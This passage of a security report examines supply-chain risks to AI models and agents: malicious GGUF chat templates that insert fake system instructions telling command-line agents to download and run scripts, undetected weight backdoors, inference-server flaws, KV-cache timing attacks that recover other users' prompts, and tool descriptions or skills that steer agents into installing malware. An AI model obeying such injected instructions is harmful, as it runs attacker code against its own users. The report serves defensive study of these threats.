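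Templates also change by accident. The tool *ggufdoctor* checks for converted models whose template is missing, broken, or produces different text from the original. It also checks whether two common programs turn the same conversation into different text. Comparing a template with the original is also a good way to detect deliberate changes, if the user has a trustworthy copy of the original.

Pillar Security warned in July 2025 that attackers could hide instructions in GGUF templates and make a hub's page display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one. It reported this to Hugging Face and to the maker of LM Studio, a program for running models at home. Both companies indicated that they didn't consider it a vulnerability in their platforms and left users to vet models themselves, which is difficult if the page users would naturally check can be misleading.

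### What malspark found

By November 2026, attackers were hiding malware in models on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan by the security project malspark of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site on November 26. Of these, 226,310 were in the GGUF format, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). Five of the GGUF repositories were malicious, about one in 45,000, and they had 2,428 downloads by November 27.

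All five were advertised as uncensored. People who want an uncensored model usually can't get one from the company that made the base model, so they expect to download it from a stranger.

Two of the five models, with 1,946 of the downloads, came from an account called Mir2k and had Windows malware attached to the end of the file. The November 26 update armed them by changing the chat template to instruct the model to begin every reply with a command that would unpack and start the malware if the user ran it. The other three models, from an account called timdedid, had no hidden program. When a message contained a common phrase, their template added a fake system instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

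Neither attack required changing the weights. The templates couldn't run commands themselves, because the software restricts what a template can do. They added text, and a person or an agent had to act on it.

ThreatRoundup dates Mir2k's repositories to November 22, whereas Faisal dates the account's two uploads to November 22 and 24. Both are probably right. The account created 14 repositories on the 22nd and left 12 of them empty, so it could have created the second model's repository that day and added the file two days later. The sources agree on the more important date, November 26, when the templates changed.

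The "2400+ Victims" in the malspark report's title is too strong. Düzgün acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Copies of the Mir2k models downloaded before November 26 lacked the trigger, and even people who downloaded them later had to run the command to be infected. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be small. But downloads reached 2,807 before Hugging Face disabled the repositories, and Faisal found a copy of one timdedid model still available on Ollama, another source of models for home use.

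The count of five malicious models is a lower bound, because the scan covered one hub on one day. It couldn't have included the fake Llama and Mistral models that JFrog studied, which Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier. The count also depended on how malspark defined malicious. The makers of another scanner, Canary, claim on their website that it found 24 dangerous templates among more than 130,000, a much higher rate than malspark's five models among 572,184 templates. Most of the 24 tried to run code directly, which works only in vulnerable software, and some may have been demonstrations. The claim is undated and self-reported, so it doesn't show that malspark missed anything.

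The larger gap is that malspark's checks couldn't detect a backdoor in the weights. Malspark looked for suspicious templates and for extra data after the end of the model, but a backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary numbers in the ordinary place. According to its own description, *c4nary*, a similar tool, doesn't read the weights' values, and reading them wouldn't help much because nobody knows what a backdoor looks like as numbers. If one GGUF repository in 10,000 had backdoored weights, there would be about 23 such repositories, and malspark would still have reported five malicious models. Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, can rebuild an infected file without the hidden program, but it copies the weights unchanged, including any backdoor they contain.

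## How can the systems that run a model be compromised?

An intruder can exploit a flaw in the software that runs the model, or find a server that its owner left open to the internet. Customers of the same service often share a server's memory, so one may also be able to work out what others have typed. These attacks don't require tampering with the weights beforehand, so a model that passed every earlier check can still run on a machine that an intruder controls.

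### From the endpoint to the chip

When the developer's agent sends "fix the failing build" to a hosted model, the request first reaches the provider's endpoint. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this layer as checking who is calling, enforcing usage limits and counting tokens for billing. Encryption normally protects her text only until it reaches the endpoint, and the layers behind the endpoint handle the text in readable form.

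The next component is the inference server software, such as vLLM, SGLang or Nvidia's Triton. People running models on their own machines often use Ollama. The software's scheduler decides which requests to process next. A driver connects the software to the accelerator, the chip that does the arithmetic, usually a graphics processor (GPU). The accelerator's own memory holds the weights and the conversations in progress.

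To produce one token, the chip has to read nearly all the weights, about 26 gigabytes for a model with 13 billion parameters at 16 bits each. The server therefore groups requests from different customers into a batch, so that one pass through the weights produces a token for each request.

The server also avoids repeating work. For every token it reads, the model computes intermediate results called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. The server stores these in the key-value cache, or KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. To write a 500-token reply to a 1,000-token prompt, it would process about 625,000 tokens instead of 1,499.

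Intruders gain different things from the three kinds of failure:

| Failure | Prompts | Weights | Credentials | Control of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw that lets an intruder run code on the server | Yes | Yes | Any that the server stores | Yes |
| An Ollama server open to the internet | Only through a further flaw | Yes, though most are public anyway | Only through a further flaw | Yes, by replacing the model |
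| A cache shared between customers | Some | No | Only if a prompt contains them | No |

### A flaw that spread by copying

A large model often runs on several machines or in several processes that exchange messages. Meta's Llama Stack sent these messages with a library called ZeroMQ and unpacked them with pickle, the format that can also run code when someone loads a model file. The software didn't check who had sent a message, so anyone who could reach the connection could run programs on the server.

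Oligo Security, which sells tools for detecting such attacks, reported the flaw to Meta in 2024 and then found nearly identical code in other projects. The developers of those projects had copied it from one another, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM".

| Software | Identifier | Affected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Versions before 0.0.41 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that can't carry instructions |
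| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | The older "V0" engine | Made the safe "V1" engine the default |
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Versions before 0.18.2 | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Versions before the June 2025 fix | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | None when Oligo published | Versions available in November 2025 | Incomplete fixes |
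| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | None when Oligo published | Versions available in November 2025 | No fix |

An SBOM would not have helped much here, because it lists components, and a few copied lines don't count as one. A company searching its SBOMs for vLLM would not have found the same flaw in SGLang. Copying also makes a flaw harder to remove, because each project has to find and fix its own copy. Orca Security has since reported three more SGLang flaws with the same cause and counted more than 20 places where SGLang's code loads pickle data.

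The flaw's severity depends on who can reach the connection. The Hacker News gives two severity scores for Meta's version, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, the unsafe code in vLLM runs on secondary machines that connect to a primary one. An attacker who has taken over the primary machine can use the flaw to spread to the others. An attacker who can redirect traffic on the internal network can also exploit it, by making the secondary machines connect to a malicious machine instead.

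Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet and says some clearly belonged to working inference servers. We can't tell from this count how many were vulnerable, because many other programs use ZeroMQ and not all of them use pickle. Oligo demonstrated the attack on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but doesn't report that criminals have used it.

### How many servers are open to anyone?

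An attacker doesn't need to exploit a flaw in a server that accepts requests from anyone. Ollama has no built-in password check. When installed directly on a computer, it accepts connections only from that computer by default, but its official Docker image (a ready-made package for running it) accepts them from any network. Many tutorials also tell users to change the default so that they can connect from other computers.

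In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned every address in IPv4, the older and still most common internet addressing system, once a day for a year. They counted each address that responded like Ollama on the program's usual port (a numbered entry point for network traffic). On the last day, February 13, 2026, they found 16,059 servers, up 53% from 10,473 a year earlier but slightly below the peak of 16,821 in April 2025.

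Some published counts are much larger. *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 hosts, but that is a total over 293 days, and 36% of the hosts appeared only once. Xu and colleagues' own total for the year was 152,137 addresses, but they saw half of these on five days or fewer, and one computer can use several addresses in a year. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) says about 300,000 servers are currently exposed but doesn't explain how it got that number. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, found 320,102 services, but these ran 15 kinds of software, and a service that anyone can reach may still require a password.

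The daily count is the best estimate of how many Ollama servers are open at one time, but it is probably too low. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, an earlier survey of every port, found that over 25% of the servers did not use the usual port. If that share still held in February, the total that month would have been at least 21,000.

A stranger who reaches one of these servers can run models at the owner's expense. They can also download, create, copy and delete models, and so replace the one that the owner's applications use. SentinelLABS regards tool use as the most serious risk, because a model with tools can carry out privileged operations, and a server without a password lets strangers give it instructions. Over 48% of the hosts list tool calling as a capability, which means that the model can write tool calls but not necessarily that any software on the machine would carry them out. Many of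 the servers may hold little of value. In January 2026, about 6,400 a day offered smollm2:135m, a model with 135 million parameters, too small for most serious work.

An attacker can obtain prompts and credentials if the open server also has CVE-2026-7482, a flaw that Cyera disclosed in May 2026. Ollama did not verify the data size stated in an uploaded model file. If the stated size was larger than the actual size, Ollama read past the end of the data into other parts of its memory, which could contain users' messages, standing instructions and keys for other services. The attacker could then retrieve what Ollama had read. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw on February 25, about ten weeks before the disclosure.

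Owners of open servers rarely install such fixes. For each of five earlier security fixes, Xu and colleagues tracked the addresses that were running older versions. By the end of the study, between 0.43% and 2.90% had upgraded, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. Even excluding those that disappeared, no more than about 8% had upgraded. The share of outdated servers often fell anyway because new servers ran newer software. The ten cloud companies with the most exposed servers accounted for 47% of the observations, so warnings from a few companies could reach many owners.

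### Reading a neighbor's prompt through the cache

The KV cache takes roughly 1 megabyte of memory per token, so an 80-gigabyte chip that holds the 26-gigabyte model above has room for at most about 54,000 tokens. A server can save space by storing the cached results for identical text only once. A token's keys and values depend on everything before it, so two requests can share cached results only up to the first difference between them. If two customers' requests begin with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions from an agent's vendor, the server can compute their keys and values once and use them for both requests.

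Sharing also makes the second request faster, so an unusually quick answer means that someone else has probably sent the same opening text recently.

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, NDSS 2025) shows how an attacker can recover other people's prompts from the order in which a server handles requests. The attack was tested on the serving software SGLang, running Llama 2 13B on a single Nvidia A100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. SGLang's scheduler gave priority to the requests that shared the most text with its cache of earlier requests. An attacker could therefore find the next token of someone's prompt by sending several guesses and seeing which one the server handled first. A second language model generated the guesses, and the process was repeated one token at a time.

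| What the attacker knew | Recovered at least in part (average) | Recovered in full (range over three datasets) | Average requests per prompt (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 31% to 90% | 1,502 to 4,843 |
| The template, but not what the user filled in | 99% | 94% to 99.7% | 948 to 3,115 |
| What the user filled in, but not the template | 98% | About 55% to 99.5% | 1,298 to 4,641 |

The headline success rates of 95% to 99% include partial recoveries, and the researchers measured them with only one other user on the server. In a separate test, they recovered nearly whole prompts with up to about 200 users. With more users, they recovered much less because new requests pushed the old text out of memory. Each simulated user sent only 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users together sent fewer than one request a second. A busy commercial server would probably be harder to attack,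 unless it kept older cache entries in ordinary memory or on disk.

The number of requests is also a practical obstacle. An attacker limited to 40 requests every three hours would need nearly five days to send 1,502, not counting the filler requests the attack also uses. Providers keep cached text for between five minutes and 24 hours, so the text could expire before the attack finished. But an attacker could use several accounts or pay for a higher limit, and some secrets take far fewer requests to recover. In one example, 60 requests were enough to recover a user's sex, age, weight and height from a known health template.

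The method would be harder to use on vLLM, which matches text in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker would have to guess a whole block at once. With ten plausible choices for each token, that could take 10^16 guesses, compared with at most 160 when guessing one token at a time.

According to Zhou and colleagues, Gu and colleagues audited 17 API providers in the second half of 2024 and detected caching at eight of them and cache sharing between users at seven. The commercial services examined in *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) have since limited each cache to one account, workspace or organization. vLLM can restrict sharing in a similar way with a "salt", a value added to the cache's labels so that only requests with the same salt match. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) dates this option to version 0.9.

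Separate caches slow responses, because people's prompts often overlap more with other people's than with their own earlier ones. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that separating users' caches increased the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% with a 13-billion-parameter model, and by 8.3% to 38.9% with a 70-billion-parameter one. It proposes sharing only the text that software judges not to be sensitive.

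Sun and Xiao show why a server can't make the shared cache safe by hiding the quick answers, as other researchers have proposed. Suppose five requests are waiting, and the first saves 70 milliseconds because its text is in the cache. If the server holds back that answer for 70 milliseconds, the four requests behind it still finish 70 milliseconds early, and the attacker may have sent those too.

Sun and Xiao replayed real traffic on a vLLM server at up to half its capacity. In one attempt, they could tell whether the cache held a particular text of at least 256 tokens, with an "advantage" of at least 0.98. Advantage is the rate of correct "yes" answers minus the rate of false ones, so rates of 99% and 1% would give 0.98. The attacker must already have the exact text and learns only whether someone used it, but that could still matter if the text were a leaked document or a draft contract.

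Random delays helped only when they averaged 9 to 16 times the time that caching saved, which would cancel its benefit. Sharing only harmless text gives no guarantee either, since anything still shared can be detected. Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another. That seems right, but the provider can't always tell who those users are. A company may serve thousands of people through one account, and some routers also combine their customers under one account.

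### Enclaves and remote attestation

All the defenses so far depend on the host. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a machine that the processor isolates so that even the machine's operator can't see or alter what happens inside. Remote attestation lets a customer check which code is running there before sending anything.

When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash, called the measurement, of the code it loads. The customer's software then sends the enclave a random number, and the processor signs a statement containing the measurement, the random number and an encryption key that belongs to the enclave. The signing key never leaves the chip, and the chip maker has certified it. The random number prevents the host from replaying an old statement.

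Her software checks the signature and the maker's certificate, then compares the measurement with the one it expects. If they match, it encrypts her prompt with the enclave's key, so the operator handles only encrypted text. She has to get the expected measurement from somewhere she trusts. Apple, for example, publishes the software images for its Private Cloud Compute service so that outsiders can inspect them. If the build is reproducible, she could also compute the measurement from the source code herself.

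An AI service needs one more step because the accelerator is a separate chip from the processor. The accelerator signs its own statement, and the code in the processor's enclave checks that statement before sending the accelerator any data. If the server loads the weights after the measurement, they also need a separate check. Without it, the person verifying the service knows which program is running but not which model.

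Enclaves now add little delay. Zhou and colleagues report that enclave mode on Nvidia's Hopper chips slows most language-model queries by less than 7%, and barely slows large models working with long texts. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data that passes between the processor and the accelerator. Hopper dates from 2022, so the delay on newer chips may differ. The purely cryptographic alternative, which computes on data that the server can't read, is far slower. One such system needed about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, so a 200-token answer would take nearly 17 hours.

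But attestation only identifies the code. An enclave running a version of SGLang with the pickle flaw would still produce a valid statement, and an intruder who exploited the flaw would be inside the enclave with the prompts. A cache shared between customers would still leak information through timing. Zhou and colleagues also describe an attack on the encrypted traffic. Services that send one token per packet reveal each token's length, and Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 29% of assistants' responses from these lengths.

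The customer also has to trust the chip maker, and the chip's key has to stay secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extracted signing keys from a server by attaching less than $1,000 worth of equipment to its memory. With such a key, an attacker can sign a statement that code is running in an enclave when it isn't. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which rules out most criminals but not the hosting company, which the enclave is supposed to keep out.

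The biggest practical limit is that customers can't set up an enclave on someone else's server. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defenses. Customers could adopt 20 of them without the provider's help, but none of those 20 used special hardware or cryptography to protect against the provider.

### Tampering with hardware and firmware

Firmware is the software built into a device, and attackers have exploited it in servers. Most servers contain a small management computer that can restart the machine or reinstall its software. In June 2025, CISA added a flaw in MegaRAC, a common brand of firmware for these computers, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. CISA didn't say who the victims were or whether any of them ran AI models.

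Researchers have shown in the laboratory that one user of a shared graphics card can damage another user's model. In 2025, a team at the University of Toronto flipped individual bits in the memory of an Nvidia card by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. A single flipped bit cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%. Nvidia recommended turning on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits. A model's owner would notice damage this severe, and steering the model's answers undetected would be much harder.

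Tampering with AI chips during manufacture or shipping is mostly a concern rather than a documented problem. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied the allegation, and the regulator published no technical evidence. Remote attestation couldn't settle such a dispute, because it relies on a statement from the chip under suspicion.

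## What do tools, skills and packages add when a model acts as an agent?

Tools, skills and packages add suppliers whose text the model reads and whose code runs on the user's machine, often with the user's permissions. Even if nobody has tampered with the model or its server, one malicious tool can make the agent act against its user's interests.

### How a description steers the agent

Suppose the developer with the failing build has given her agent two tools for searching programming documentation, each from a different supplier. Before the model acts, the agent software puts every tool's name, description and permitted inputs into the text the model reads. The model then picks a tool, and the software adds the result of each call to the conversation before the model picks again.

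The model normally sees everything about a tool except its code. If one tool's description reads "Searches documentation" and another's reads "The official and most accurate source, always use first", the model can't check the second claim and may believe it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six agencies from five countries, warns that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. It recommends a standard format for descriptions that leaves out persuasive language.

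A tool's description can do harm even if the tool never runs. Shen, Feng and colleagues explain in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) that the model reads the description in the same text as the instructions it is supposed to follow, and can't reliably tell the two apart. For example, a documentation tool's description could include instructions for using the file-reading tool, and the model might obey them. Someone who checked only the documentation tool's code would miss those instructions.

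The tool description is therefore a dependency, much like a library. A supplier wrote it and may be able to change it, and it affects what the agent does. A backdoor learned from training traces or a router that alters the call in transit can also cause a bad tool call, but someone who writes tool descriptions can cause one without either.

Once a tool runs, it can usually reach far more than its job requires. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *MalTool* that a tool doesn't see the user's request or the agent's earlier steps unless the model passes them on as inputs. But it inherits the agent's access to files, often including one that stores passwords and keys. A tool that only converts dates could read the keys to a company's cloud account.

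### Servers, skills and packages

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It can run on the user's machine or on the supplier's. A skill is a set of instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes tools, which expose operations, from skills, which package the know-how for using them. For example, an MCP server might let an agent query a company's accounts, and a skill might explain which queries to run at the end of the month. An ordinary software package is code for other programs to use.

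| | MCP server | Skill | Ordinary package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before use | Varies by platform; outsiders can't read the code of a server that runs only on the supplier's machines | Varies by marketplace; the user can read the text | None for first uploads to npm or PyPI, the main repository for Python |
| Later changes | At any time if the supplier runs it; otherwise when the user updates it | When the agent fetches it again, or when someone edits the local copy | At any installation that doesn't name a version |
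| Permissions | Those of the account that started it, or whatever account access the user gave the supplier | The agent's | Those of whoever installs or runs it, which may be the agent |

The security company Snyk reported that postmark-mcp, an MCP server available on npm, harvested its users' emails. Limiting the server to the permissions it needed might not have stopped this, because a server that handles email needs access to email. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Skills Are Not Islands* that a published skill still referred to postmark-mcp and that other skills in the same repository depended on that skill.

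The same researchers looked at an attack that compromised axios, an npm package for sending web requests. They found that 3,413 skills depended on axios, 3,345 of them only indirectly, through another dependency. Jia and colleagues trace the problem to installation commands that don't name a version, so the agent installs whichever version the repository currently offers. All 3,413 skills were exposed to a compromised version, but not all of them necessarily installed one.

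The largest documented case involves skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. In February 2026, The Hacker News reported that the security company Koi had audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills, and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. Of these, 335 included instructions to install false prerequisites, which put Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs, on users' machines. The skills in this campaign, which Koi called ClawHavoc, had plausible names such as "youtube-summarize-pro".

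Koi updated *ClawHavoc* (2026) on February 16, when its count of malicious skills had more than doubled to 824 and the marketplace had grown to over 10,700 skills. If Koi had checked all of them by then, the malicious share had fallen to under 8%. Some of the new malicious skills posed as security scanners.

Other counts from the same period are higher. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, cites Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the skills it analyzed carried malicious code. Shen and colleagues cite a scan of 3,984 ClawHub skills that found at least one security issue in 36.82% of them, and 1,467 malicious payloads. But 36.82% of 3,984 is 1,467, so the two figures probably describe the same skills, and a security issue can be much less serious than malware. Koi's 12% is the better estimate for early February, because SC Media reports that the audit covered every skill then on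 ClawHub.

ClawHavoc tricked people in much the same way as the fake Privacy Filter on Hugging Face, by asking them to run something. The trick is more dangerous in a skill because the agent also reads the instructions and may carry them out itself. Unit 42 notes that a skill has the agent's full authority, so a malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to.

### Skills that depend on other skills

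A developer who reads a skill before installing it may still miss most of what it depends on. Jia and colleagues downloaded 1.43 million public skills and built a program to trace what each one relied on. About 37% depended directly on another skill, a package or an outside service, but only 1.4% had a field for declaring dependencies. In the rest, the dependencies appeared somewhere in the instructions or scripts.

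A skill called windows-95-web-designer lists three other skills and no packages as dependencies. But those three rely on further skills, and the full list comes to 1,938 components, including 1,754 packages.

A skill's name does not reliably determine which skill an agent will get. About 59% of the skills shared a name with at least one other, and the contents nearly always differed. An instruction to "use the code-review skill" could therefore result in agents using different skills on different machines.

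The tracing program seems accurate enough to support these findings. On 500 skills that two researchers had labeled by hand, 92% of the dependencies it reported were real, and it found 98% of those present. The security results need more care. In the table by Jia and colleagues, 194 skills had some connection to publicly reported malicious skills, and 26 of them (about 13.4%) inherited it purely through their dependencies. The text gives that percentage as a share of all skills, which would be nearly 200,000.

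The other 168 were themselves labeled malicious, so reading the first skill would have found most of the known malicious cases, but only 2% of the skills that relied on axios. A reviewer with limited time should therefore read the skill itself for bad instructions and use software to list the packages it relies on.

### Package names that models invent

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an agent tries to install one, the installation normally fails. But if someone has registered the name, the agent installs whatever that person uploaded. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

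Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked the packages they named against the live repositories. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that didn't exist. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, was at 4.8%, so the best open models have caught up, while commercial ones have barely improved.

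Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of up to 6.1%, partly because of confusion between the name a program uses to load a package and the name used to install it. Python programs correctly load the image library Pillow under the name PIL, but a command to install "pil" refers to a different package.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) found this problem in coding models that people run on their own machines. A classifier flagged 179 of 823 package recommendations (21.7%) as invented. The 2024 figure for open models was the same, but only by coincidence, since only about half of the flagged names didn't exist. The others were real entries on PyPI with suspicious descriptions or histories, most commonly "pil". These entries aren't necessarily malicious, but an agent can't protect itself just by checking that a name exists.

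Few people seem to be registering the invented names so far. The five models invented 2,282 different names, and 25 of these had been registered about six months later. Of those 25 packages, one contained malware and npm removed it, two were empty, and Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22.

To estimate the risk roughly, suppose 4% of the packages an agent tries to install are invented, and each invented name is equally likely. If one of the 2,282 invented names belongs to a malicious package, the agent would install malware about once in 57,000 attempts. If the 22 uninspected packages were also malicious, the rate would be about once in 2,500.

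A determined attacker could do much better, because some names come up far more often than others. The five models had 104 invented names in common, which accounted for 42% of all mentions of invented names. Some of the 104 are unavailable because the repositories block certain names and reserve others for particular organizations. An attacker could still cover a large share of the mistakes by registering a few dozen names for free.

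Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public from April 30 to November 7, 2026, which allowed a test of whether publication attracted registrations. It apparently didn't, since 1 of 104 published names was registered, compared with 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones. But the main comparison could only have detected a rise from 1% to about 10% or more, and few people may have seen the list. The models also still suggest at least 23 names that hosted malware until the repositories removed it.

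The study tested single answers rather than agents that look up packages before installing them. Looking up a name should catch most packages that don't exist, but it won't catch a package that an attacker has published.

### What scanners catch

Platforms could scan tools before offering them to users. To test such scanning, Hu, Jia and colleagues had AI models write 1,300 small malicious tools covering 13 behaviors, such as stealing files or using up the computer's processing power. Each tool cost one to three cents to make with commercial models. The researchers then hid such code in 5,727 real tools and ran six scanners on both sets. They also tested a combined scanner, which flags a tool if any of the six does, and measured false alarms on 1,147 repositories of harmless tools.

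The table gives results for three of the scanners and the combined scanner. The first column of figures is an average over the 13 behaviors.

| Scanner | Tools with hidden malicious code that it missed | Harmless repositories that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs | 99.7% | 0% |
| Bandit, which looks for insecure Python code | 14% | 63% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner, made for agent tools | 63% | 0.6% |
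| Combined scanner | 8% | 66% |

The combined scanner has the best accuracy in the paper, 81%, but 86% of the test samples were malicious, so flagging every sample would have scored 86%. The scanner also flagged two-thirds of the harmless repositories, and a platform that blocked that many would soon drive suppliers away.

Cisco's scanner is more useful than its average suggests. It caught 80% to 90% of the hidden tools that copied out the user's data or files, with almost no false alarms. It did badly on tools that slowed the machine down or put false records into the agent's memory, which are also harder to define as malicious. Deleting a file, another of the 13 behaviors, is normal for a tool that cleans up disks but alarming in a weather tool, so a scanner would have to compare the code with the tool's description.

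All the malicious code came from the researchers' own generator, and real attackers may write theirs differently. A scanner that reads only code would also find little in a ClawHavoc skill if the harmful part was a sentence telling the user to install something else.

### The gap between the audit and what runs

A skill can change after a reviewer approves it and before the developer's agent loads it. The marketplace may store only a web address, in which case the publisher could change the file at that address. Malware on the developer's machine could also edit the saved copy. In both cases the skill is still listed as approved, although nobody has reviewed the version the agent loads. The flaws in Diffusers were similar, since the library checked one thing and ran another.

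Shen and colleagues propose a system called SIGIL to close this gap. A committee of auditors reviews and votes on each skill. Auditors put down a deposit, which they can lose if they vote against the consensus or if a later finding overturns their vote. A registry that nobody can secretly alter then records the skill's hash, its permitted actions and the audit report. Each time an agent requests the skill, a loader recomputes the hash, compares it with the record and enforces the permissions before the model reads the text.

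In its designers' own tests with 1,079 real skills, SIGIL detected all tampering with local copies, as a hash comparison should. The committee's verdicts were 97.6% accurate, and it wrongly approved 1.5% of malicious skills. Fetching a record took between 52 and 158 milliseconds on average, which a user would hardly notice. The design assumes that honest auditors hold most of the total reputation, and that the companies behind the agents build the loader into them.

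The hash check is the most convincing part, and it doesn't need a committee or deposits. A company could record the hashes of the skills it has approved and refuse all others. But a hash covers only the skill's own files. Jia and colleagues found that 22% of skills call an outside service, which can change while the skill's hash stays the same. Similarly, if an approved skill says to install the latest version of a package, the package can change without affecting the hash.

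SIGIL did less well against skills that are harmless separately but harmful together, stopping 90.2% of these attacks. For example, one skill might gather customer records into a file, and another might back up new files to a public folder. An auditor who reviews them one at a time has no reason to reject either.

### Weighing the defenses

CISA announced the agencies' guidance on agents on May 1, 2026. Its broadest rule is that organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them unrestricted access. An agent breaks this rule if the developer lets it run any command she can run. Many companies will ignore such strict advice because agents are most useful when they have access to something important, so the more specific recommendations will probably have more effect.

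Fixing the versions of tools is one defence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions and rechecking it regularly. Fixing versions would have protected users who already had a good version of axios when attackers released a bad one. Like pinning a model, it doesn't help if the chosen version was already malicious, as the ClawHavoc skills were. Users also can't fix the version of a server that runs on the supplier's machines. An old version keeps its flaws, so the regular checks matter as much as the list.

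Limiting permissions reduces the damage from a bad tool that gets through. The agencies describe a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool the agent uses inherits all of that access and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the attacker is acting under the agent's genuine identity. The agencies advise giving each agent only the access its task needs and checking permissions at every request, because an agent whose permissions are checked only at startup may keep access it should have lost.

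Isolation means running the agent where it can't reach anything valuable. The developer could give her agent a copy of the source code on a separate machine, with no passwords and with network access only to a few approved addresses. This is probably the most useful of the four defenses, because it works even if nobody has recognized the tool as malicious. But the agent's work eventually has to leave the isolated machine, and if a malicious tool has added harmful code to the repair, the developer will bring that code out when she accepts the repair.

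Human approval is the easiest defense to add, but also the one most easily weakened by overuse. If an agent makes 200 calls a day and each takes ten seconds to check, the developer needs more than half an hour a day to check them all, and will probably stop reading them long before that. The agencies sensibly reserve approval for actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network, and they want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

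Installing a new package or skill should be on that list as well. It happens rarely enough for a person to review each request properly, but the prompt has to give her enough information to decide. ClawHavoc's victims could have refused to install the false prerequisites, but went ahead because they were following the skill's instructions. A prompt with only the question "Install pil?" would not help much either. A better prompt would show who published the package, when they registered the name, and that the image library she probably wants is called Pillow.

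## What can a router between user and provider see and change?

A router can read and change anything that passes between the user and the provider. This follows from how routers work, so it is true whether or not the operator is honest.

### Why people use routers

A router lets a developer who uses models from four companies have one account, one key and one bill instead of the usual four of each. Her software sends every request to the same address, and if a provider stops responding, the router can try another (failover). Some routers also charge less than the providers do. Crosley (2026) notes in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that routers are especially common in regions where direct access is restricted, expensive or subject to quotas.

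Customers differ widely in how much they know about a router's operator. A company can run its own router, often with the open-source program LiteLLM. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports over 240 million downloads of LiteLLM's ready-made package, though automated systems probably account for many of them. With a self-hosted router, no extra company reads the traffic, but one machine holds the keys to every provider. Crosley describes a LiteLLM flaw, fixed in August 2026, that let any logged-in user make the program send those keys to an address they chose.

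Customers of a documented commercial router can identify the company that runs it and hold that company to a contract. One such router, OpenRouter, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers. *KeyPooling* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter handled about 2% of the world's language-model tokens in May 2026.

Anonymous resellers sell cheap access to models on marketplaces such as Taobao, or give it away in online communities. The customer may know only a reseller's web address, and the reseller may be buying from someone else. In one example Crosley quotes, a Taobao seller gets access from a larger aggregator, which sends the requests through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. All of them can read the text, but the customer has chosen only the Taobao seller.

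Most of these routers only forward requests. The customer names a model, and the router decides which account or provider to use. Other routers also choose the model, for example by sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. *Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can word a query so that this second kind of router keeps picking the expensive model. Customers have grounds to complain about a substituted model only if they asked for a particular one instead of paying the router to choose. A forwarding router can also substitute a model during failover, if the backup is a different model from the one requested.

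### Two encrypted connections

The web's standard encryption, Transport Layer Security (TLS), protects data between the two ends of a connection. A request through a router uses two such connections. Suppose the developer has put a router's address into her agent's settings and types "fix the failing build":

1. The agent opens a TLS connection to the router and checks its certificate. The certificate is genuine, because the router really does own that address.
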